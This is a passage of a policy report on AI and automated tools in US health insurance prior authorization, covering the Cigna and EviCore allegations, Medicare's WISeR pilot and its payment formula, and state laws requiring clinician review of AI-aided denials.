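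The subcommittee had better evidence of how an insurer can push reviewers towards denial without any algorithm. In late 2021, more than 100 Humana reviewers attended training sessions on long-term acute care hospitals, which provide the most expensive care after a hospital stay. Denial was the correct answer in both sample cases, and one presentation stressed the high cost. In 2022, Humana's denial rate for these hospitals was only 7% above its pre-pandemic rate. The report emphasises a 54% rise between 2020 and 2022, but Humana had relaxed its rules in 2020 because of the pandemic.

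In August 2025 the court dismissed the claims against Humana based on state statutes but allowed those for breach of contract, breach of good faith, unjust enrichment and fraud to continue. The *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), which sets out both sides' plans for exchanging evidence, records the ruling. Humana therefore faces a fraud claim that UnitedHealth does not. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) says that both sides expected to finish exchanging evidence on schedule, and they filed another *Joint Status Report* (2026) in July. The Humana case has produced less public evidence so far than the UnitedHealth case.

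### PxDx and the batch signature

Cigna allegedly used an automated tool called PxDx to deny claims. These denials come after the patient has received care, so the harm is mainly financial.

Cigna's doctors allegedly signed denials in batches, at about one claim per second. That figure comes from the complaint, as reported by HEALTH CARE un-covered, and no court has tested it. If it is right, the doctors could not have opened the patients' files.

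A fast denial can be correct. If a clinic sends the same bill twice, or a policy excludes a service altogether, there may be nothing in the medical record for a doctor to judge. Signing denials in batches is much harder to defend when the stated reason is medical necessity, which depends on the patient. The doctor's signature then suggests that someone with medical training considered the patient's case, even though nobody did.

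Cigna is fighting the suit. Like UnitedHealth, it has also said generally that AI does not determine whether it approves or denies care. That statement has limited relevance here because even a very simple program could produce a list of claims for a doctor to sign. The main issue is whether the doctor looked at anything besides the list.

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* began in a California federal court on 24 July 2023 (Albarazi, 2026, *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026*). On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reported for Law360, a legal news service. They argue that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case. The size of the proposed class does not show how many of the denials were mistaken.

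### EviCore's adjustable threshold

EviCore belongs to Cigna but also works for more than 100 other insurers, and its decisions affect about 100 million people. Most of what is known about its scoring system comes from journalism, not a lawsuit. In October 2024, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum published an investigation based on internal documents, company data and dozens of interviews, nearly all of them anonymous.

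EviCore's algorithm reads the information a doctor's office enters and estimates the chance that the request will be approved. It can approve a request immediately but cannot deny one. Anything it does not approve goes to nurses and doctors, who apply EviCore's guidelines, and only a doctor can issue a denial.

Five former employees said EviCore could raise or lower the score a request needs for automatic approval. Some insiders called this "the dial". EviCore could review every request scoring below 95% if it wanted more denials, or only those below 75% if it wanted fewer.

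Suppose, as an invented example, that 600 of 1,000 requests score 95% or more, 250 score between 75% and 95%, and 150 score lower. With the threshold at 75%, staff review only the lowest 150, and if they deny 40% of those, there are 60 denials. With the threshold at 95%, they also review the middle 250, and if they deny 12% of those, the total rises to 90. Raising the threshold increases denials by half in this example, even though the patients, guidelines and reviewers are the same.

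The 30 extra denials could still be correct. A low threshold might let through scans and procedures that patients do not need, and reviewing more requests would catch some of them. The former employees' more serious allegation is that EviCore moved the threshold when the company was not saving insurers enough money to justify its contracts, sometimes without telling the insurers. Under some contracts, EviCore keeps part of what it saves. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that changing the number of reviews did not seem to break any standard. He was more troubled by payments that reward a reviewer for cutting spending.

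Human review could also be quick. Gail Miller, a physician who joined EviCore in 2018, said she had to decide at least 15 cases an hour, or one every four minutes, often outside her specialty. Four minutes is far longer than the one second per case alleged in the Cigna suit, but it would not be enough to read a long record.

In one case from the investigation, EviCore twice refused to approve an examination of the heart arteries of Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old former welder from Ohio. He died of cardiac arrest a few months later, in March 2022. Three of the four heart specialists the journalists consulted thought the examination was appropriate, while the fourth would have started with a different test. ProPublica attributes the refusals to EviCore's guidelines, so the case is better evidence about the guidelines than about the threshold.

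In a statement for EviCore, Cigna said that it uses algorithms only to speed up approvals, that its decisions follow the guidelines for every client, and that the staff who develop the algorithms work separately from reviewers. All three claims could be true even if EviCore moves the threshold to increase savings. Reviewers would receive more cases but would not need to know about the change.

EviCore also said that the most common reason for a denial is that doctors leave out necessary information. A suit against its main competitor shows why that explanation needs checking. Carelon, then called AIM, allegedly set its fax machines to accept only five to ten pages and denied longer requests for lack of documentation. Carelon denied the allegations and settled for $13 million in 2022. In the invented Nevada case, a ten-page limit would have cut off page 11, which proves that the patient qualifies.

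Documents from CVS give firmer evidence that savings can influence how many requests an insurer reviews. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, CVS tested a model designed to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many requests that the company thought it should deny. In 2022 CVS shelved a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the company would lose too much in savings. CVS said its software could not issue a final denial, but its reviewers could see the software's recommendations. The company said it did not instruct reviewers to consult them.

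### A target, a signature and a threshold

Requiring a physician to sign every denial would change little in any of these systems, because physicians already sign them. The systems would need different remedies, because careful reviewers would make more difference in some than in others.

A coordinator working under a target like the one reported at naviHealth can know a patient well, see that the patient needs another week, and still have a reason not to approve it. Better training would not remove that reason. If the allegations against Cigna are true, its doctors' skill made no difference because they never used it on the individual claims. Even if every reviewer at EviCore read each file properly and applied the guidelines honestly, the number of denials would still depend on a setting that none of them controls.

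An insurer could add AI-drafted briefs to any of these arrangements. It could rate reviewers on how often they agree with the brief, let physicians approve briefs in batches, or adjust how many requests receive one. Briefs would make batch signing harder to detect. Claims signed at one per second look suspicious to anyone who checks the times, but with briefs, each denial would come with a page of reasons about that patient, and the file would look the same whether or not the physician had read it.

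## The Medicare pilot in six states

Most of what the public knows about the systems at UnitedHealth, Cigna and EviCore comes from lawsuits, a Senate inquiry and insiders. The federal government has published many of the rules for its own programme, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Under this model, private companies use AI to help review requests in traditional Medicare, and a clinician must review every denial. The pilot began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031.

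WISeR relies on a human signature, as insurers do, and also pays for each denial that stands. The payment formula is public, but outsiders still know very little about the AI.

### Thirteen services and six companies

Traditional Medicare's regional contractors check only a small share of claims before paying them, according to the Government Accountability Office's decision *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). CMS wanted to try the methods of Medicare Advantage plans. Its notice announcing the pilot, *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), reports that some of these plans could approve requests almost instantly when a service had very clear criteria.

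CMS chose 13 services for the first year, including epidural steroid injections, implanted nerve stimulators, skin substitutes for chronic wounds and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Bair (2026), in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, calls the choice defensible. The services have public coverage criteria, are usually elective and are rarely the first treatment for a condition. They can also harm patients who don't need them, and CMS had earlier reports of possible fraud or waste. CMS left out emergency care and services that would be risky to delay substantially. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that in April CMS postponed two of the services, deep brain stimulation and a spinal procedure, to allow more time for preparation.

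A different company reviews the requests in each state: Zyter in Arizona, Genzeon in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Cohere Health in Texas and Virtix Health in Washington. CMS picked them from 66 applicants.

### The path of a request

Suppose the invented patient with the damaged disc lives in Arizona and has traditional Medicare. Her clinic can ask Zyter to approve the second injection in advance, but it doesn't have to. If it gives the injection without asking, Zyter reviews the bill before Medicare pays, and the clinic may not get paid. If Zyter requests the records and the clinic sends nothing within 45 days, Medicare denies the claim. Bair warns that long payment delays could lead clinics to demand deposits or stop offering a service, which would reduce access even if no claims were formally denied.

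When a clinic requests approval in advance, the company first checks that the request is valid. It dismisses a request that lacks a Medicare number, for example, without considering medical need. If the request is valid, the company compares the record with Medicare's coverage criteria, using both clinicians and what CMS calls "enhanced technology." It should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. An approval is valid for 120 days.

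CMS calls a denial at this stage a "non-affirmation". Before issuing one, the company must have a clinician review the request and confirm that it does not meet the criteria. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires the clinician to hold an appropriate licence. The company may also deny a request for technical errors or insufficient information, so a denial does not always mean that someone judged the treatment unnecessary.

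The clinic can then resubmit the request as many times as it likes and ask to speak with a reviewer who has expertise in the patient's condition. Medicare's appeal rights apply to denied claims, not denied requests, so to file a formal appeal the clinic would have to give the injection anyway, submit a bill that Medicare will certainly refuse, and appeal that refusal. A clinic that cannot risk the cost of an implant has to keep resubmitting or give up.

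### How the companies earn their money

A company earns a fee when it denies a request and the denial stands. It earns nothing for an approval. CMS calculates the fee in four steps:

1. It works out what Medicare typically spends on a visit involving that service in that area, not counting the patient's share.
2. It deducts the percentage of claims for the service that Medicare's contractors in the state refused on medical grounds in 2025, since Medicare was already saving that money.
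3. It takes 25% of what remains.
4. It adjusts the result for quality. A company with at least 85% of the available quality points receives the full fee, one with 60–84% receives 95% of it, and one with less than 60% receives 90%.

For example, if Medicare typically spends $1,000 on a visit and contractors used to refuse 10% of claims, the full fee is $225. A company with middling quality scores would get $213.75, and one with the worst scores would get $202.50. When the company reviews a bill after treatment, CMS applies the same percentages to the amount Medicare would have paid.

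The company loses the fee if the clinic resubmits the request within 120 days and wins approval. It also loses the fee if someone successfully appeals the denied claim, and CMS takes the money back if it has already paid. The company keeps the fee if the clinic gives up or waits more than 120 days before submitting a new request that wins approval.

These terms come from the May 2026 edition of CMS's guide for the companies. If the guide differs from the companies' signed agreements, the agreements take precedence. The guide's reductions for poor quality match those in a separate CMS reporting guide, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained by suing the agency. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) gives EFF's analysis of the reporting guide and other records. Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic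 Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration* reports a lower share of the savings, up to 20%, but CMS's guide is the better source.

CMS argues that the formula discourages careless denials. A company can earn only one fee per patient for a given service but must pay to review every resubmission. This deters careless denials when reviews are expensive. If each review cost $40 to $50, which is what an insurer spends on one round of manual processing, a first review and three resubmissions would use up $160 to $200 of a $225 fee. But the companies use AI partly to make reviews cheaper, which weakens the deterrent.

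The reduction for poor quality is weaker still. A company that fell from the top band to the middle one could make up the lost income with about 5% more paid denials, and one that fell to the bottom band with about 11% more. A company can lose its fee for a wrongful denial only if someone appeals, which in this pilot usually means that a clinic has first treated the patient without being paid. CMS can also take stronger action by withholding payments, demanding a corrective plan or removing a company from the pilot.

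The formula gives the company a reason to choose software, staffing levels and workloads that produce more denials. It is not evidence that any clinician denied a request for financial gain, and CMS does not require companies to pay their clinicians per denial. CMS could have avoided this incentive by testing prior authorization and AI on the terms it already uses for its regional contractors, which it pays for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide.

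### What the AI does and what the clinician does

CMS's rule on clinicians governs who makes the final decision to deny, but the companies can use AI for almost everything before that. The software can extract facts, mark criteria, choose which requests need closer attention and recommend a denial. CMS's guide sets no minimum time for the clinician's review and does not require her to read the record before seeing the software's findings.

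Genzeon, for example, markets a system in which AI summarises the clinical documents and compares them with the guidelines, and people review the complex or borderline cases. A clinician using it would start from an AI-drafted brief and so risk automation bias. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports EFF's view that human review protects patients only if reviewers have enough time and the authority to override the AI.

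EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records of how the pilot works, including any tests of the software for accuracy, bias or invented facts. By early November, EFF had received about 1,800 pages. Its list of what they contain includes contracts, status reports, audit rules, complaints and company applications, but no test results. CMS is still producing records and may hold results it has not yet released. For now, nobody outside the pilot can tell how often the software is wrong or how often a clinician corrects it.

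Innovaccer may have approved the first requests in Ohio without having AI or a clinician judge medical need. About a month before the launch, it told CMS that its software would be incomplete and not fully tested, and that the company would approve every request automatically until the full version was ready. CMS had refused to delay the start. According to EFF, some features were still unfinished or untested in April.

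Bair proposes that each company disclose whether its AI extracts documents, sorts requests or recommends decisions. He also wants every denial to include the exact criterion, the missing evidence and the type of problem: paperwork, medical need or an earlier treatment that the patient has not tried. CMS could require both without changing the software, and the more detailed denials would give clinics something definite to answer.

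### Letters to four companies

Between January and March 2026, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about their performance. EFF obtained the letters and some of the replies, which became public on 27 October. The Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes them.

| Company and date of letter | CMS's complaint | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|
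| Genzeon, New Jersey, 6 February | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days | Took full responsibility and reported fixing most of the causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio, 20 February | Portal due on 5 January still not working after an extension to 5 February | None released |
| Zyter, Arizona, 27 February | No decision letters sent to clinics or patients; possibly inadequate handling of complaints | Blamed a late start and technical faults that did not affect clinical review; reported meeting deadlines from 28 February |
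| Virtix Health, Washington, 17 March | Blank or incomplete decision letters; "denial patterns that raise questions" about compliance | None released |

Most of these complaints are about administration, so they are poor evidence about the quality of the AI or the clinicians' judgement. But a missing letter can do as much harm as a wrong decision. If a clinic isn't told why a request failed, it can't send the right records, and if it doesn't know a request was approved, it will keep the patient waiting.

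Only the letter to Virtix questions the denials themselves. Its consequences are in dispute. Representative Suzan DelBene of Washington said that CMS had ordered the company to submit a corrective plan for missing the 72-hour limit, and EFF also describes Virtix as the company that had to submit one. Virtix told Healthcare Dive in June that it had not received a corrective action plan and expected CMS to recommend improvements from time to time.

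Hanson sees the letters as oversight working as it should, and there is a good case for that view. CMS noticed the failures within weeks, set deadlines and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's pay. But the letters are also evidence of a rushed start, because CMS launched the programme six months after announcing it, despite a warning from one of its own contractors.

### Approval rates

CMS had not published comprehensive results by June 2026, when 31 House Democrats asked for them in a letter released by Rep. DelBene's office (2026). The available approval rates come from the press and from EFF's records. The table compares them with the earlier figures for traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage.

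| Programme | Period | Requests decided | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISeR in Texas, at first | Early 2026 | Not reported | 62% |
| WISeR in Texas, later | Early 2026 | Not reported | 84% |
| WISeR in Washington | January to March 2026 | Not reported | Less than half |
| Traditional Medicare's existing list | Fiscal year 2024 | About 628,000 | 77% |
| Medicare Advantage | 2024 | 52.8 million | 92% |

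The Texas figures come from Washington Post reporting. They probably date from the first three months, because AASM, a professional body for sleep medicine, notes that EFF cited them in its March complaint. Traditional Medicare's 77% is a fairer comparison than the 92% in Medicare Advantage that critics often use, because its existing list and the pilot's both concentrate on doubtful services. Texas started well below 77% and ended above it.

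PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that 62% of requests were approved on first submission and that the rate rose to 84% after physician review. This rise could be the best available clue to what the clinicians contribute, but it can be read in two ways. The software may have approved 62 of every 100 requests and sent the other 38 to physicians, who approved 22 of them. In that case the physicians were not just signing what the software gave them, though the figures do not show what it had recommended. Alternatively, 38 requests may have failed at first, and 22 of them succeeded after the clinics resubmitted them or spoke with a physician. More than half of the patients refused at first would then have had a valid request and had to wait for approval. Cohere Health could settle the question by publishing the decisions at each stage.

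In Washington, Virtix denied more requests than it approved between the launch and a status report of 30 March. Together with one other company, it denied more than 20,000. Unfamiliar paperwork probably explains some of these denials, and Cohere's chief medical officer expects approval rates in Texas to improve as doctors learn what to send. Washington's approval rate is low enough to need a better explanation, particularly since CMS had questioned Virtix's denials two weeks before the report. An independent clinician could re-examine a sample of the denied requests to find out how many met Medicare's criteria.

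### Waiting times

Since 5 January, the companies have had 72 hours to answer requests sent through their own portals, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Internal status reports from the first few months describe many late answers, including one request that had been pending for 83 days. Cohere, however, reports that most approved requests in Texas get an answer the same day.

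After a company makes its decision, a clinic still needs a tracking number to bill Medicare, and a Medicare contractor can take 24 to 36 hours to generate it. Virtix Health's *WISeR in Practice* explains that CMS advised companies to announce decisions before the number exists to avoid delaying care. In Arizona, some doctors gave treatment that Zyter had approved and then had their bills refused because the number was missing. The House Democrats therefore asked CMS for the full time from submission to payment, since the 72 hours seem to cover only the company's decision.

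In April, the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals, which reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. Hospitals lose income when procedures are late, which gives them a reason to exaggerate, and 16 hospitals in one state cannot represent the whole pilot. But their estimate is so much longer than CMS's target that the delay would be serious even if they had exaggerated greatly.

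*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. In February he learned on arrival that he now needed approval, and he had to come back about a month later. In Ohio, doctors who answered a feedback survey in March described patients in tears from pain while they waited. People with complaints are more likely to answer such a survey, so it cannot show how common these cases were, but it does show that some delays hurt patients.

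### Fewer injections and implants

On 26 October 2026, the medical journal JAMA published the first independent measurement of the pilot's effect. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University used records from about 2,200 hospitals and 49,300 clinics to count visits at which traditional Medicare patients received a WISeR service.

Researchers compared the six pilot states with all other states and the District of Columbia, before the launch (2024 and 2025) and after it (January to June 2026). Their method, difference-in-differences, estimates the pilot's effect as the change in the pilot states beyond the change elsewhere. For instance, if injections fell by 2% in the other states and by 17% in the pilot states, the estimated effect would be a fall of about 15%.

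| Service | Change in monthly visits | Change relative to the earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −109.6 | −15.0% |
| All other WISeR services | −56.3 | −19.5% |

These results come from HealthDay (2026). Together, they imply a fall of roughly 16% across all the services. TechTarget reports that the researchers saw no significant change in services that did not need approval, which makes a general decline in outpatient care an unlikely explanation. Arnold Ventures, a foundation, paid for the study. One author disclosed ties to the foundation and the other to a Massachusetts insurer.

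The study is good evidence that the pilot reduced the use of these services, but Neprash says it cannot show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. It counts a patient who avoided a pointless injection the same as one who gave up on a useful one. Some of the missing treatments may have been delayed rather than cancelled, given the delays in those months. A longer study could check whether use rebounded later.

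The study also cannot isolate the effect of AI. All six states received prior authorization, new companies, a new payment formula and AI on the same day, and no state received prior authorization with human reviewers alone. The ambulance trial suggests that prior authorization without AI can also reduce the use of services. Use can fall even if no requests are denied, because some clinics will not bother to submit them.

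Savings will also be difficult to attribute to the reviews. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, KFF expected only a modest effect in the first year. Skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the listed services, and rising prices account for most of the growth in that spending. CMS changed how Medicare pays for skin substitutes nationwide at the same time as the pilot, so a fall in spending would not by itself show that the reviews worked.

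### CMS's defence

CMS argues that Medicare should not pay for care that fails Medicare's own rules, and the pilot does not change those rules. Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS office in charge of the pilot, has also said he expected approval rates to differ from those in Medicare Advantage, particularly at the start. CMS audits the companies' decisions, and clinics can correct a request any number of times.

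The agency also has a plan to reduce the burden on reliable clinics. Since July, those that submitted at least ten requests and had at least 90% approved can become exempt for a year or more. A company may set a lower threshold, and Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* announces one of 80%. This should spare many patients an unnecessary wait. It helps less when the company's decisions are in doubt, because a clinic would also fail the test if the company wrongly denied its requests.

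This is a reasonable case for reviewing the listed services, but a much weaker one for paying companies per denial or keeping the AI's role obscure. CMS could keep the review while changing how it pays the companies and making the AI's role clear.

### The dispute in Congress

On 12 May 2026, GAO concluded that CMS should have sent Congress its notice launching the pilot before the programme took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance, but GAO disagreed because the notice imposes new requirements on clinics and could affect decisions on their claims. GAO's conclusion concerns procedure and does not establish that anyone wrongly lost care, but it allowed opponents to seek a repeal through a special congressional process.

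That attempt failed in July, when the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution by Senator Ron Wyden. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the vote followed party lines. Opposition had been broader in the House, where a Republican-majority committee unanimously added a ban on funding the pilot to a spending bill in June. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running.

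The temporary law expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents another chance to cut off the funding. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

CMS has considered expanding the pilot. A planning document from June 2025 lists air ambulance transport, cancer treatment, MRI scans and drugs without public coverage criteria as possible additions. Some of these would need urgent decisions, so delays like those of early 2026 could do far more harm. If one of the drugs were denied, the clinic would have no published rule to check the denial against.

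## Who answers for a decision that a draft has shaped

Several people and organisations contribute to a denial that begins as an AI-drafted brief, and the law treats each differently. Most American rules, like those of the Medicare pilot, require a clinician to take part in the decision. The rules vary widely in what the clinician must do before signing, and they seldom give the patient anything if the decision is wrong.

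### One denial and five parties

In another version of the example, the invented woman with the damaged disc is 58, lives in Washington State and has coverage through her job at a furniture factory. Her employer's plan is self-funded, which means the employer pays for workers' care with its own money and hires an insurer to run the plan. As before, the brief misses page 11 of the fax and recommends denial, and a physician signs. She appeals, and two months after the denial the insurer finds the page and approves the injection. By then she has lost two months' wages because she was in too much pain to stand at her workbench.

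| Party | What it controls | What it can say in its defence |
|---|---|---|
| Software maker | How well the software reads faxes, and whether it distinguishes a missing fact from an unreadable page | The insurer chose the settings, and it was the physician's job to check the record |
| Insurer | The choice of software, the reviewers' workload, and whether the brief recommends denial | A licensed physician decided, and the clinic's note gave no figure for pain relief |
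| Reviewer | Whether to open the fax, ask the clinic for more records or sign | The brief reported no evidence of relief, and the insurer allowed only a few minutes per case |
| Employer | What the plan covers and which insurer runs it | It hired specialists and does not see its workers' medical records |
| Regulators | Inspections, guidance and penalties | The state has little authority over this plan, and the federal Department of Labor has no specific rule on AI |

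All five defences could be true at once. The accountability gap arises when several parties contribute to a wrongful denial, each can blame another, and the patient cannot make any of them answer for the harm.

The woman's appeal corrected the decision, but it did not repay her lost wages or require anyone to fix the software, which may misread the next patient's fax in the same way. For some patients, a successful appeal comes too late. In *Establishing a National Framework for AI-Influenced Health Insurance Coverage Decisions*, a policy memo to Congress and federal agencies, Patrick and Adamala (2025) note that appeals can take 15 to 30 days or longer, while a stay in rehabilitation usually lasts from days to several weeks.

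She would also find it hard to sue. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on private employers' benefit plans, generally lets a patient sue for the benefit a plan refused but not for the losses the refusal caused. Once the insurer has approved the injection, she has little left to claim.

ERISA requires a plan to give every claim a "full and fair" review, and it requires the employer to act in plan members' interest and monitor the companies it hires. But the government has not yet explained what a full and fair review requires when AI is involved, according to KFF, and patients have so far failed in lawsuits accusing employers of neglecting these duties in their health plans.

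The Department of Labor can bring cases too. It accused one large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk without judging medical need in each case, and the settlement created a fund to compensate patients. This is a useful precedent for batch denials, though the allegations did not necessarily involve AI. The same case would be harder to bring over the injection, because the insurer could produce a signed page of reasons about the patient.

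### Why a signature satisfies a sole-basis rule

If the woman had bought her own insurance, or her employer had bought a policy instead of paying for care directly, state insurance law would apply. *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's, 2026) lists seven states that passed laws this year on how insurers use AI. The table applies six wordings, some of them older, to a physician who reads the brief, agrees with it and signs without opening the fax. *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that courts have only begun to consider how much human review is "sufficient". The last column therefore interprets the texts and isn't settled law.

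| State | Main requirement for a denial on medical grounds | In force from | Is it enough to read the brief and sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | AI may not be the "sole basis" for the denial | July 2026 | Probably |
| Georgia | A person must first conduct a review in which a clinical peer "participates", and AI may not "supersede" the peer's judgment | January 2027 | Probably |
| Arizona | The insurer's medical director must "individually review" the denial and use "independent medical judgment" | End of June 2026 | Doubtful |
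| Utah | The person deciding must use "independent medical judgment", with an exception for specialist advice | January 2027 | Doubtful |
| California | A qualified clinician must decide after considering the patient's history and circumstances | January 2025 | Probably not |
| Washington | A licensed clinician must decide after "reviewing and considering" the same things | June 2026 | Probably not |

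Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2635* (2026) contains a typical sole-basis rule. Insurers may use AI for the first review of a request, but not as the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading it on medical grounds. In the injection case, the denial has two bases, the software's finding and the physician's agreement. The rule sets no minimum for what the physician must contribute, so her signature is enough even if she added nothing to what the software wrote.

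A patient's lawyer could argue that if a physician merely agrees with the AI's draft, the AI is the only real basis for the denial. A court might accept that, but the patient would have to prove what the physician failed to do, and the signed brief would be evidence against the patient. The rule does clearly prevent software from issuing medical denials with nobody involved. This is worthwhile, but most insurers say they already don't do it.

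Iowa adds stronger requirements for requests made from January 2027. When a physician has requested the care, the reviewer must be a physician in the same or a similar specialty and must sign a statement of the specific reasons. The insurer must also attest to the reviewer's training and expertise. None of these rules requires the reviewer to open the patient's record. A different reviewer must consider the relevant medical records, a step that would have uncovered page 11, but only if the patient or clinic appeals, which happens in a small share of cases. The clinic can, however, insist on speaking with a qualified reviewer within seven business days of the denial.

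The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) bars AI from sending out a denial before human review has taken place. Another version of the bill prohibited using AI as the sole basis for a denial, but the operative part of the law as passed does not. The clinical peer, roughly a clinician in the same field, only has to participate in the review. The law also bars AI from superseding her judgment, which protects her if she disagrees with the software but does not apply if automation bias leads her to agree.

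Arizona and Utah require a reviewer to do more than agree with a recommendation. Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) never mentions AI, but it forbids the medical director to rely solely on recommendations from "any other source", which covers a nurse or an outside company as well as software. The director must also review each denial individually, which seems to rule out signing them in batches. But the words "the denial" suggest that someone or something has already proposed one before the review starts, whereas a duty to review the request would have left the outcome open.

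The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) uses almost the same words but makes an exception. A reviewer who is unfamiliar with the patient's condition may consult a specialist and then need not exercise independent judgment, but still may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. The exception is sensible because a general physician should usually defer to a specialist on conditions in that specialist's field, such as spinal conditions. Insurers that use AI to review requests must also disclose this to the state, the clinicians in their network and every member.

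"Independent medical judgment" is a demanding standard, but it is hard to enforce. A physician who saw the recommendation first may believe that she reached her own view, and a regulator cannot inspect her reasoning. It is easier to check whether she took a specific step, such as opening the patient's file.

California and Washington come closer to requiring such an act. California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) reserves medical denials for licensed clinicians who are competent to judge the specific issues. It requires them to consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) uses very similar language and adds that AI may not be the "sole means" of denying care. A physician who read only the brief would have trouble showing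 that she had considered the woman's history, because the brief omitted the most important part.

An insurer could still argue that the reviewer considered the patient's history by reading the AI's summary of it, because neither law explicitly requires reading the original documents. Indiana's wording is clearer. According to Crowell & Moring, insurers there may not use an automated system to downcode a claim (pay it as a cheaper service) on medical grounds unless a person has reviewed the patient's medical record. If a state applied that wording to denials, an insurer could hardly claim that reading a summary was enough.

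Two other parts of Washington's law would help in a case like the injection. If an electronic request lacks the information needed for a decision, the insurer must ask for it within one day, so a finding of "undocumented" should lead to a question, which the clinic could have answered by pointing to page 11. The insurer is also responsible for AI that its contractors use, so it can't avoid its duties by hiring an outside reviewer. Most of the country has no figure for the percentage of denials that AI aided. Insurers in Washington will have to state it in future annual reports, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin in National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

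All six rules have the same weakness because they apply only to denials on medical grounds. An insurer might call the injection denial administrative, arguing that the clinic failed to document the relief. KFF notes that state laws on AI do not necessarily cover administrative decisions. The label matters most when a brief marks a criterion "undocumented", because that finding can be treated as either a medical conclusion or a paperwork problem.

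These rules don't necessarily bring the patient any money either. In Iowa, the insurance commissioner enforces the AI rule and can suspend a company's right to conduct reviews if the company repeatedly breaks the law. Under the same act, if an insurer misses its deadlines in an audit of a clinic's bills, the commissioner can make it pay the claim with 10% annual interest. The act provides no comparable payment to a patient who received an unlawful AI-based denial.

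### The rules for Medicare and Medicaid

Medicare Advantage plans may not decide medical necessity with software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and a health professional must review every medical denial. KFF traces these requirements to regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024. They suit a tool such as nH Predict well, since a plan that ended a nursing stay only because similar patients had gone home by day 17 would be ignoring that patient's circumstances.

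The rule is less useful against a bad brief. In the original Nevada version of the injection case, the software considered the patient's individual circumstances but got one of them wrong. A physician then reviewed the denial, at least formally. The plan would still have broken the separate rule against being stricter than original Medicare, because the patient met the criteria, but she would have to appeal to prove it.

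In 2024 the government proposed further rules on bias and discrimination in Medicare Advantage plans' use of AI, but the Trump administration did not adopt them. Medicaid's rules are older and do not address AI. They require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any denial by a private Medicaid plan, and a state can add conditions through its contracts, such as disclosure of AI use. Washington's legislators left private Medicaid plans out of their 2026 law but declared that they intended to add them as soon as feasible.

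### State rules and federal law

Even the best-worded state law would not protect the woman at the furniture factory. ERISA exempts private employers' self-funded plans from most state insurance law, and KFF expects that it would also override state AI laws on claims review. Most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans. Many may not realise it, because an ordinary insurer runs the plan and sends the letters.

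The Trump administration also wants to override state AI laws more generally, but Congress has not passed a law to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast recounts in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would displace some state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute and reports EPIC's argument that neither the president nor the commission has the power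 to set state laws aside.

The main bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would probably leave the insurance laws alone. It would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for developers of very large AI models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill preserves state rules for companies that merely use AI, as insurers do.

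The bill may soon preserve even more state law. In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed that it override only state laws less protective than the federal one. Her Republican co-sponsor has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and she has not released the full text. The National Governors Association has also asked Congress to let states keep governing AI in the areas they already oversee (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). With Democrats about to control both chambers, a broad federal override looks less likely than it did a year ago. ERISA, however, is already in force and blocks state rules for more patients than any of these proposals has so far.

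### The European approach

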